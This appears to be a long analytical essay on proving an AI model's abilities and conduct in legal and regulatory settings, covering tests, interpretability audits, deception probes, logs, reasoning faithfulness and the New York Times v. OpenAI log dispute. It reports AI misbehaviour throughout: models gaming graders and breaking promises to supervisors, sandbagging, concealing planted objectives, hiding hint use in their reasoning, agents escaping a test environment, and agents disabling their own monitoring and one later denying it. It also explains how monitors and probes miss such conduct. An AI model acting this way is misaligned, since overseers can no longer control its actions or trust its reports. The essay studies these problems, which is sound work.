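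This could explain a result that seems to conflict with it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the effect of adding a line at the start of the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task. But a drop this large would make a test much less likely to detect cheating. Ten attempts would have a 98% chance of revealing at least one case at the 34% rate, but only a 52% chance at the 7% rate.

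Evaluation awareness weakens claims about a model's abilities less than claims about its tendencies. A model cannot solve a hard problem merely because it recognises a test, so a success is good evidence of ability. A failure could be sandbagging, but testers can train the model on correct solutions and see whether its score rises. They have no equivalent check for tendencies, because training a model to cheat would create the tendency they want to measure.

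### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

Developers may also create this problem through ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developer wants or to do whatever the grader rewards, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

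Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

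| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version would therefore score as more honest than the early version on a safety test in which the grader obviously rewarded honesty, because it broke 9% of its promises there and the early version broke 24%. But the late version broke its promise more than twice as often as the early version when the documents said that the grader wanted the task finished.

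These were unfinished versions of one model, o3, so the figures do not describe the version that customers used. The researchers also tested versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Those versions shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Putting the grader's preferences in training documents instead of the prompt makes the experiment harder for a model to recognise. Some models still identified similar choices as tests and picked the answer they thought the tester wanted.

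A company that relies on good test behaviour therefore has to argue that the model would behave the same way when it is not being graded. OpenAI added a similar caution to the GPT-6 Astra card a few days after publishing it: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Evidence from how the developer made the model

All the evidence so far comes from watching a model fail or refuse. A developer can strengthen a claim of inability by also showing why the model should lack the ability. One way is to remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes this for models that anyone can download, where an attacker can switch off the filters and train away the refusals but cannot easily add the missing knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that removing certain data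 can prevent harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but says it is unclear how targeted and effective the technique can be.

Filtering makes it less likely, before any testing, that the model has the ability. Suppose a test detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present. If good records of filtering persuade a court or regulator to start from a 5% chance that the model has the ability, instead of 20%, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5% instead of 2.4%. Whether the model recognises tests does not affect the filtering evidence, because that evidence comes from the developer's records and not from the model's behaviour.

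But the filter has to work. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents that passed the filter and finds nothing hazardous, up to one in 1,000 of all the documents that passed could still be hazardous, at 95% confidence. That would be a million documents in a collection of a billion. A model might also work out the missing facts from harmless ones, or find them with a search tool. Filtering should work best for specialised knowledge that has few other uses. It is a poor defence against hacking, which relies largely on the same skills as ordinary programming.

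### Why inability claims expire

An inability claim applies to a particular model with the tools available at the time, and new models soon gain the missing ability. The UK AI Security Institute reports that models completed less than 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023, and that the best ones completed 50% two years later. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could not use the inability argument that Goemans and colleagues published less than two years earlier.

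An old model can also become more dangerous as people build better tools for it or invent new kinds of attack. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor for new attacks after release and commit in advance to revising the safety case when they appear.

Once a model has a dangerous ability, Buhl and colleagues suggest that its developer could argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use the ability to cause a catastrophe. Red-teaming can support the first claim, up to a stated level of effort. The second claim is about the model's tendencies, so the evidence for it is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested. The developer may also have to revise this claim after new incidents. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents that had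 come to light in cybersecurity evaluations. A developer can sometimes argue instead that a model lacks the dangerous ability, as Google DeepMind did in arguing that a model could not yet scheme against its developers, but this argument no longer works once a model gains the ability.

Elicitation is therefore most useful for the incapacity claim, although its results are useful only for a limited time when deciding whether a model is safe to release. It is poor evidence for a rate claim, because the hours an expert needs to break a model do not show how often it fails with ordinary users. It can reveal a hidden tendency if testers happen to find the trigger, but failing to find one proves little.

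The expiry date matters less in a lawsuit about a past event. Suppose a customer claims that a bank's chatbot revealed an account number to a fraudster in 2026. If experts in 2027 have better tools and still cannot get the same model to reveal an account number, the fraudster probably could not have done so either. The bank can use this argument only if it has kept that version of the model and the instructions and software that ran with it.

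## Looking inside the model

A model that recognises a test can change its behaviour, but it still has to compute its answer, and anyone with the model's files can record every number in that computation. If researchers could work out what those numbers mean, a developer would not have to rely on the model's behaviour alone as evidence. Interpretability researchers can do this for some of them, but so far their methods are much better at showing that something is present in a model than at showing that it is absent.

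### Four kinds of tool

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An expert might want to use these activations to check a vendor's claim that its hiring model ignores gender.

The simplest tool is a probe. The expert records the model's activations on applications by men and by women, then trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the probe does no better than guessing on new applications, the model could still encode gender at another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. If the probe does better than guessing, that would disprove a claim that the model does not identify gender, but it would not show that the model uses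 gender to reject anybody.

A probe finds only what the expert trained it to find, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from unlabelled activations. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands, and researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an early version that exploited a trick it called "sneaky" while features for backdoors and malware were active. In the hiring case, an expert might find that no gender feature becomes active while the model scores applications. This would be weak evidence unless the dictionary contains a gender feature and researchers have labelled it correctly.

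To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. They often compute a steering vector, the average difference between activations from two contrasting sets of prompts, and add or subtract a multiple of it while the model runs. If subtracting a steering vector for gender changes no hiring decisions, the decisions probably do not depend on that vector, but the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

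The newest tools turn activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The descriptions sometimes identified a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. A negative finding would be descriptions that never mention gender, but the descriptions can leave things out. They also contain inventions, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. The researchers trust a theme that recurs across several tokens more than a single detail.

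### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can measure how well such tools find a hidden tendency by deliberately training one into a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, a kind of automated grader. The biases included scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advised seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

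*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, hostile prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts. The result shows that access to weights and training data helps, but not how much of the help came from the model's internals.

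Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later studies therefore use AI agents as auditors. The agent in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) found the same planted objective 13% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the task to a different agent, which had no access to the training data. It succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with the activation-to-text tool and in under 3% without it, according to Noqta (2026). But when agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they found the invented documents almost immediately, and the tool did not help.

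AuditBench is a much broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation.

| Tools available to the agent | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
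| Conversation, plus varied raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus varied openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The two best methods in the table need no access to the model's internals. Tools that use the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. They made almost no difference on a second group, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the two groups with the strongest training against confession. The honesty vector hurt results because it often made models admit to misconduct they were not prone to, and the agent then followed false leads. The agent also did not always use good evidence. When one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, the dictionary showed features about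 programming-test formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much a failed search should lower the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour. If that probability starts at 20% and the audit never raises a false alarm, a failed search with a 58% chance of detecting the behaviour lowers it to about 10%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, which would lower it only to about 16%. False alarms would weaken the evidence further, but AuditBench cannot measure them because all its models have a planted behaviour.

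An audit's power also depends on what the auditor is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and let an auditing agent talk to the models and use tools to examine their internals. The agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often, so an audit that found no bias would be stronger evidence against a claim of race discrimination than against one of age discrimination. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, audits before release can catch models that sabotage work openly, but automated agents working alone miss subtler sabotage, so people still have to read the transcripts.

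### Whether probes work on new cases

Researchers train a deception probe on examples of deception, which they usually get by telling or training a model to lie. A developer needs to know whether the probe also detects deception that nobody told or trained the model to produce.

In an encouraging 2025 result, Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, trained a probe on simple instructed lies and tried it on more elaborate deceptions. With the threshold set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary replies, it detected 95 to 99% of the deceptive ones. Apollo still considered this insufficient as a robust defence, and researchers had constructed the test cases.

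Probes were less dependable in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise, where another team was trying to defeat them. Taylor and colleagues report that deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks, although reading transcripts had failed to identify it. But odd habits planted in the models, such as using double negatives, also triggered the probes. The testers could not easily work out what score should count as suspicious, so they did not know how far to trust the correct result. The probes were apparently detecting something that often accompanies deception but also occurs without it.

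Unlike a false alarm, a missed deception does not prompt anyone to investigate. A developer cannot count the misses in real use, because nobody has a list of the real deceptions to compare with the probe's results.

Companies use probes anyway, because running them on every reply takes little compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect cheating on tasks as it happens, though Goodfire sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that monitor the company's internal traffic, with probes first, ahead of AI reviewers and investigators. If later layers examine only what a probe has flagged, the system cannot catch more than the probe does. A probe that catches 95% of cases, followed by a reviewer that recognises 90% of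 those, would catch about 86% of all cases.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Interpretability can also help with models that behave well because they recognise a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 by turning 50 activations from each transcript into text. On ten of 16 evaluations, the signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its answers or written reasoning. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

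Anthropic measures how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. It computes a steering vector from prompts that do and do not describe a test, subtracts it while the model takes a safety test, and counts the misbehaviour again. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cites this work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

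Results for later models are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when Anthropic suppressed that model's sense of being tested, the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Its overall rate of misbehaviour stayed below that of two earlier models in which Anthropic had not suppressed this sense. Suppression increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in previous models.

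If misbehaviour rises when researchers suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, the original test probably made the model look safer than it is. But the steering vector they use may also affect something else, such as general caution. Removing caution would make any model behave worse. Researchers can compare the result with the effect of a random vector of the same size, but this only rules out that any disturbance would have had the same effect.

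If nothing changes, either the model's good behaviour did not depend on recognising the test, or the edit failed to remove the recognition. The activation-to-text tool can partly check whether the edit worked. In three safety tests where Opus 4.6 had shown signs of recognition, the signs became rarer as the researchers subtracted more of the vector. The same caution applies to simply counting recognition. Anthropic's internal measurements found it in about 29% of Mythos Preview's test scenarios, and *Evaluation Awareness* treats behaviour in the other 71% as a more reliable guide. This is justified only if the measurements caught most of the recognition, which nobody has established.

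### Why a clean reading proves little

Researchers can check a positive finding by editing it and seeing whether the model's output changes. When Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet, the activation-to-text tool's description at the end of the first line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into an activation and used the difference to steer the model. About half the time, the new line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. A negative finding leaves nothing to edit, so the developer has to argue that the tool would have found the tendency if it were there.

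Several experiments show how a tool can miss something that is present. One version of the activation-to-text tool read a layer just before the midpoint of the model with the planted objective. Its descriptions mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes named the invented research paper. Descriptions from another version, which read a layer two-thirds of the way through, never did. Feature dictionaries have a similar weakness. Earlier auditing agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on data that included the invented documents but failed with one trained on data without them. An auditor looking for an unknown tendency does not know which layer to read or which data to include.

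In a test that gave Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model also mentioned being tested more often than the tool detected that it recognized the test. The tool sampled only 50 tokens from replies thousands of tokens long, but even its descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit mention showed no sign of that recognition.

A better tool may find what an older one missed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading the concepts a model represents at its middle layers, partly by discarding noisy data. In their tests, the new version found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably. An examiner who found nothing with the old version would therefore need to repeat the search with the new one.

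The tools also cover only part of each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure coverage as

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (variance of the activations)

The tools score 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean perfect reconstruction, so their descriptions miss 20% to 40% of the variance. The missing part may be unimportant, or it may include the one signal the auditor needs, because a rarely used trigger could account for a tiny share of the variance.

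To correct for all this, a developer would need to know how often its tools miss hidden tendencies that arose on their own, but there is no collection of confirmed examples to test the tools on. Deliberately planted tendencies are an imperfect substitute, partly because narrow training of the kind Sheshadri and colleagues used changes a small, readable part of a model's activity. The tools may therefore find planted tendencies more often than they would find hidden tendencies in a real audit.

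### How reliable the methods might become

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been among the most hopeful about interpretability. In a 2025 essay, he set Anthropic the goal of using it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He argued that developers who could look inside a model might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks and determine what dangerous knowledge the model has. A developer with such a tool could support an incapacity claim without relying on how hard its red team had tried.

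In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) does not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". Two reasons are that researchers have no known truth to compare their readings with and that it is hard to prove deception is absent. Nanda still wants interpretability to be one of several layers of defence, because methods that study only behaviour can also fail.

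Amodei and Nanda differ partly because they apply different standards. Amodei's goal was to detect most problems, while Nanda doubts that anyone can reach high reliability against very capable systems. A civil court might accept a method that falls well short of Nanda's standard, but it would want to know the method's error rate, and nobody can supply one for hidden tendencies that arose naturally.

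Research teams have since lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from fully reverse-engineering models towards problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

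Lindsey says the work has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more. Better monitors would help, but the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood". A developer that told a regulator that a clean internal scan showed its model had no hidden tendencies would be claiming more for these tools than Anthropic does.

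### Explaining failures and checking repairs

These methods are more useful to developers when they already know that something went wrong. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The activation-to-text tool showed that the model represented the user as really a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. That led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search for and find training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

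In a product liability case, an explanation like this could help either side. It would let the claimant identify a specific defect and trace it to the developer's data. It could also help the developer argue that the defect appears only under certain conditions, which were absent from the claimant's conversation.

The same readings can help show that a repair worked. After removing the faulty examples and retraining, a developer could check both that the model answers in English and that it no longer represents English-speaking users as Russian. If the Russian answers had stopped but the model still represented these users as Russian, the fault might return with other prompts. This check loses its value if the developer has trained the model to produce clean readings, because the model may then have learned to keep the fault in a form the tool cannot detect.

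Causal edits can also repair a model. Karvonen and Marks found racial and gender gaps of up to 12 percentage points in realistic hiring tests. They then identified the directions in the models' activations that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models ran. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case and were usually under 1 point. The change in hiring decisions, which anyone can measure, proves that this worked. The edit adds a reason to expect the improvement to hold for untested job adverts.

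Internal evidence can currently only supplement behavioural evidence for a claim that a behaviour is absent. In the earlier example, a clean test with a detection power of 0.9 reduced the probability of the behaviour from 20% to 2.4%. A clean internal reading with a power of 0.3 would reduce it further to about 1.7%, if the reading raises no false alarms and its misses are independent of the test's. The internal reading adds more if the model recognises tests, because the behavioural evidence is then weaker.

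Investigators can use these methods on a past incident only if the model still exists. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the evaluation nonprofit METR's 91-page report on the incident and found no mention of activations or interpretability. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not either. Henry adds that the tools might not have helped much, since Google DeepMind's researchers say that most such tools struggle with long agent runs in complex environments. But a developer that keeps the exact version of the model and the full text it processed can recompute the activations years later and analyze them with whatever tools exist by then.

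## Logs and other records of what the model did

Logs are the best evidence for a claim about a single incident because they record what the model did, while tests and internal scans provide evidence about how it tends to behave. Suppose a customer says that a bank's chatbot gave a fraudster an account number on March 3. If the bank has a complete log, somebody can read the conversation and see whether the number appears in it. A complete, searchable log can also support a claim about a period, such as that the chatbot disclosed no account numbers in March. Logs are much weaker evidence that a model cannot do something or has no hidden tendency to do it.

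### What a usable log contains

The bank's log is only as good as its answer to the question of what it could have missed. It needs at least the following:

- *Full coverage.* The log should include every conversation in every product, including those that reach the model through another company's software. Consecutive numbering makes gaps visible.
- *Model version and settings.* An expert needs to know which network wrote the reply, under what instructions and with how much randomness.
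- *Everything the model received.* This includes the developer's hidden instructions, uploaded files, retrieved web pages and anything the software remembered from earlier conversations.
- *Tool calls and their results.* An agent can send a damaging command and then write a harmless summary of its work.
- *Timestamps.* If the fraudster logged in at 10:02 and the chatbot first mentioned the account at 10:05, the fraudster had another source.
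- *Protection against alteration.* The other side will ask whether the company edited the log after the complaint.
- *Long enough retention.* The log has to survive until the claim arrives, which may take years.

A hash chain is a common protection against alteration. Software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry together with the hash of the entry before it. Changing one old entry changes every later hash. An outsider who keeps a copy of the latest hash each day can therefore prove it if the company rewrites earlier entries. But a hash chain does not show that the software recorded every event.

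A second record from a different system can fill that gap. The bank's account database, for example, probably keeps its own list of requests. If the database received no request for the customer's details during the conversation, and the chatbot had no other way to get them, it could not have disclosed them, even if the chatbot's log is incomplete.

### Why replaying the prompt does not settle the matter

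Without a log, the bank might send the same prompt to the chatbot again. As in the chatbot lawsuits, a harmless second reply would prove little, since chance or an update can change the answer. A web page the model read in March may also have changed. Even with the same version and settings, a disputed reply that appears once in 1,000 tries will not appear in 100 replays about 90% of the time.

Replay is more useful when the company has kept the exact version of the model and everything the model received. An expert can then feed in the disputed reply and read off the probability of each token. A single token that the software could not have selected can be evidence of forgery. For example, the software may have drawn only from the 50 most likely tokens, while a claimant's screenshot contains one that ranked 3,000th at that point. Small rounding differences would not explain such a gap, so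 that version almost certainly did not write that reply under those conditions. A low probability for the whole reply is not evidence of forgery, because any particular long reply is improbable.

### Turning a clean log into a number

Nobody can read ten million conversations, so companies use another model as a monitor to search them. Suppose the bank's chatbot held ten million conversations in a year, the bank logged 95% of them, and its monitor catches 80% of disclosures. The monitor finds none. The search was then as informative as a perfect check of

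10,000,000 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 7,600,000 conversations

The 95% upper confidence bound on the disclosure rate is about 4 in 10 million, using the rule of three (3 divided by 7.6 million).

That bound describes the rate in similar use. A claim about the past year is slightly different, because the number of disclosures is already fixed. Each disclosure had a 24% chance of escaping notice, either because the bank had not logged it or because the monitor missed it. If there had been three disclosures, the chance of all three escaping notice would have been only 1.4%, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that there were no more than two.

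Both calculations are valid only if the missing 5% of conversations resemble the rest. If the missing conversations all came from one business customer that runs the chatbot on its own computers, the log contains no information about that customer's use, and the chatbot could have disclosed something in all 500,000 conversations.

The 80% detection rate is even harder to defend. The bank might measure it by collecting 500 known disclosures, real or staged, and finding that the monitor flags 400, but the result holds only for the kinds of disclosure in that collection. A monitor that nobody had tested on such tricks might miss an account number that the chatbot hid in a web address or spelled out in the first letters of a poem's lines.

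| Share of cases the monitor catches | Upper bound after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 in 10 million |
| 40% | 8 in 10 million |
| 10% | 32 in 10 million |
| 0 | None |

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents has the same limitation. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that the system reviewed tens of millions of agent runs in about five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate red-teaming, and none reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Blockchain News' *OpenAI GPT-5.4 monitors AI agents misalignment* puts coverage above 99.9% of traffic, so missing logs hardly matter unless the agents behaved differently in the unusual setups the system did not cover. The monitor also did better than employees at reporting problems. This comparison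 is useful, but it cannot reveal cases that both missed, so the monitor's detection rate for scheming is unknown.

A monitor may also identify a concern only after the agent has completed an action, as OpenAI's guidance for business customers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns. The guidance advises customers in that situation to preserve the request and response identifiers, the tool calls and their own application records. Those records could later show how far the agent got.

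### Legal duties to keep records

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The provider and the business using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, but a companion chatbot usually falls outside the category.

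These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reports. The new date for stand-alone systems, including hiring and credit models, is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. For systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA.

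A log that complies with the AI Act may not be enough to prove that a model did not do something. Article 12 requires logs to record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, which need not include the full text of every exchange. The Act's minimum retention period is also only six months, while under the new Product Liability Directive an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A company that deletes its logs after six months could therefore face a claim two years later with no record of the conversation.

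US federal courts have no general rule about how long a company must keep its logs. The duty to preserve evidence begins once the company can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if the company then fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence and, as a result, loses evidence that cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The judge may presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company, or tell the jury to, only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of it. A company that disobeys a direct order to preserve or produce evidence can face similar penalties under Rule 37(b), which does not require that finding of intent.

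### The ChatGPT conversations in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

The largest dispute over AI logs so far is a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They say OpenAI trained its models on their articles and ChatGPT reproduces the articles for users, which both sides call regurgitation. OpenAI says regurgitation almost never happens. Because that is a claim about frequency, the best evidence for or against it is what ChatGPT wrote to its users.

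Many of those users had deleted their conversations. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who oversees the exchange of evidence, declined to make OpenAI preserve everything but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would. Under Wang's *Order* (2025), OpenAI then had to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" required it. A further *Order* (2025) records OpenAI's objection that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the relatively few it had destroyed could not matter much. That autumn the court ended the general duty to keep newly deleted chats.

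OpenAI's objection would be sound if users deleted conversations at random, but the publishers suggested that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall may delete the evidence afterwards, Futurism reports. If users deleted a third of all conversations, and regurgitation was ten times as common in those as in the rest, the rate across all conversations would be four times the rate in the surviving logs, even if billions of conversations survived.

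The two sides also fought over how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant chats, but Wang refused. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision in January 2026 and rejected the argument that production would invade users' privacy. By then OpenAI had made about 19 billion redactions to remove identifying details, so many that Wang called the data unusable. OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation.

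OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on the same sample of 20 million conversations that the company had resisted producing. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim matches in the sample, or 1.2 per million conversations, and the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The company also ran a test in which more than 68,000 replies about 710 articles contained no regurgitation, but this result is much less informative than the logs. By the rule of three, it leaves open a rate of up to about 44 per million replies, even if every reply counts as independent.

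At 1.2 per million, ten billion conversations would still include about 12,000 verbatim matches. The search covered only exact copying, so it would not have counted close paraphrases.

The publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), dispute that the sample is fair. In a July motion for sanctions, they allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them, and kept deleting after Wang's order. They say it replaced about 10% of the conversations originally chosen for the sample, which left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it had no tool for searching large sets of logs, although it had already built and used one. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to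 prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

In their motion, the publishers ask the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample, to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, and to forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise. If the court agreed, OpenAI could not try to prove the negative, whatever the true rate of regurgitation was. The motion was still pending when both sides asked for summary judgment in September, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

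OpenAI presents the dispute as a matter of privacy. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the users have nothing to do with the case and that the Times at first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. But Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would collect less data and keep it no longer than it needed.

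Privacy conflicts most with the need for logs when a claim is about how often a model does something, because such claims require the conversations of millions of people who are not involved in the case. But removing names does little harm to a count of copied articles. In an injury case, privacy is less of an obstacle because the claimant usually wants the court to see their own conversation. The company has to be able to find that conversation, though, and it cannot know in advance which ones will lead to claims.

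As a partial solution, a company can delete the text of old conversations and keep only a hash of each message. If a claimant later produces a transcript, the company can hash its messages and check whether they match the stored hashes. This would expose a forged reply without requiring the company to store what anyone wrote. The hashes would not show that a claimant had left out a message in which the chatbot gave a helpline number, because nobody can reconstruct a message from its hash. Changing even a comma in a message also prevents a match. Data protection law may still treat the hashes as personal data.

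### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can log it. If a hiring model wrote that it marked down a rejected applicant because she might have children, the log would be strong evidence of discrimination. Reasoning that covers only her skills would be much weaker evidence that the model did not discriminate.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model with rewards for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned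 to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of six versions of the experiment it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that gender affected a decision, and that the model's reasoning would mention gender 25% of the time if so. If the reasoning never mentions gender, the chance falls only to about 16%. The rate of mention in hiring may be lower than 25%, since Claude 4 Sonnet never mentioned race or gender in the changed decisions that Karvonen and Marks examined.

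Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. A model can use a hint without mentioning it in writing, but it may be unable to plan a long break-in without writing out the steps. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, found that monitors caught more misbehaviour when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. Monitors were generally more accurate when the reasoning was longer. Most of the models tested could be monitored fairly well, but not perfectly.

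A court would therefore have reason to give such records some weight in a case about an agent's long sequence of actions, but very little in a case about a one-word hiring decision. It would also want to know how the developer trained the model, because if training rewards reasoning that looks well-behaved, the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of the record while still acting on them.

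### Records that the system can change

Logs are weaker evidence of what a model did if the model could have altered them. AI agents often have permission to change the software they run in, which may include the software that records them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring of their own work. One of the agents later denied having done so.

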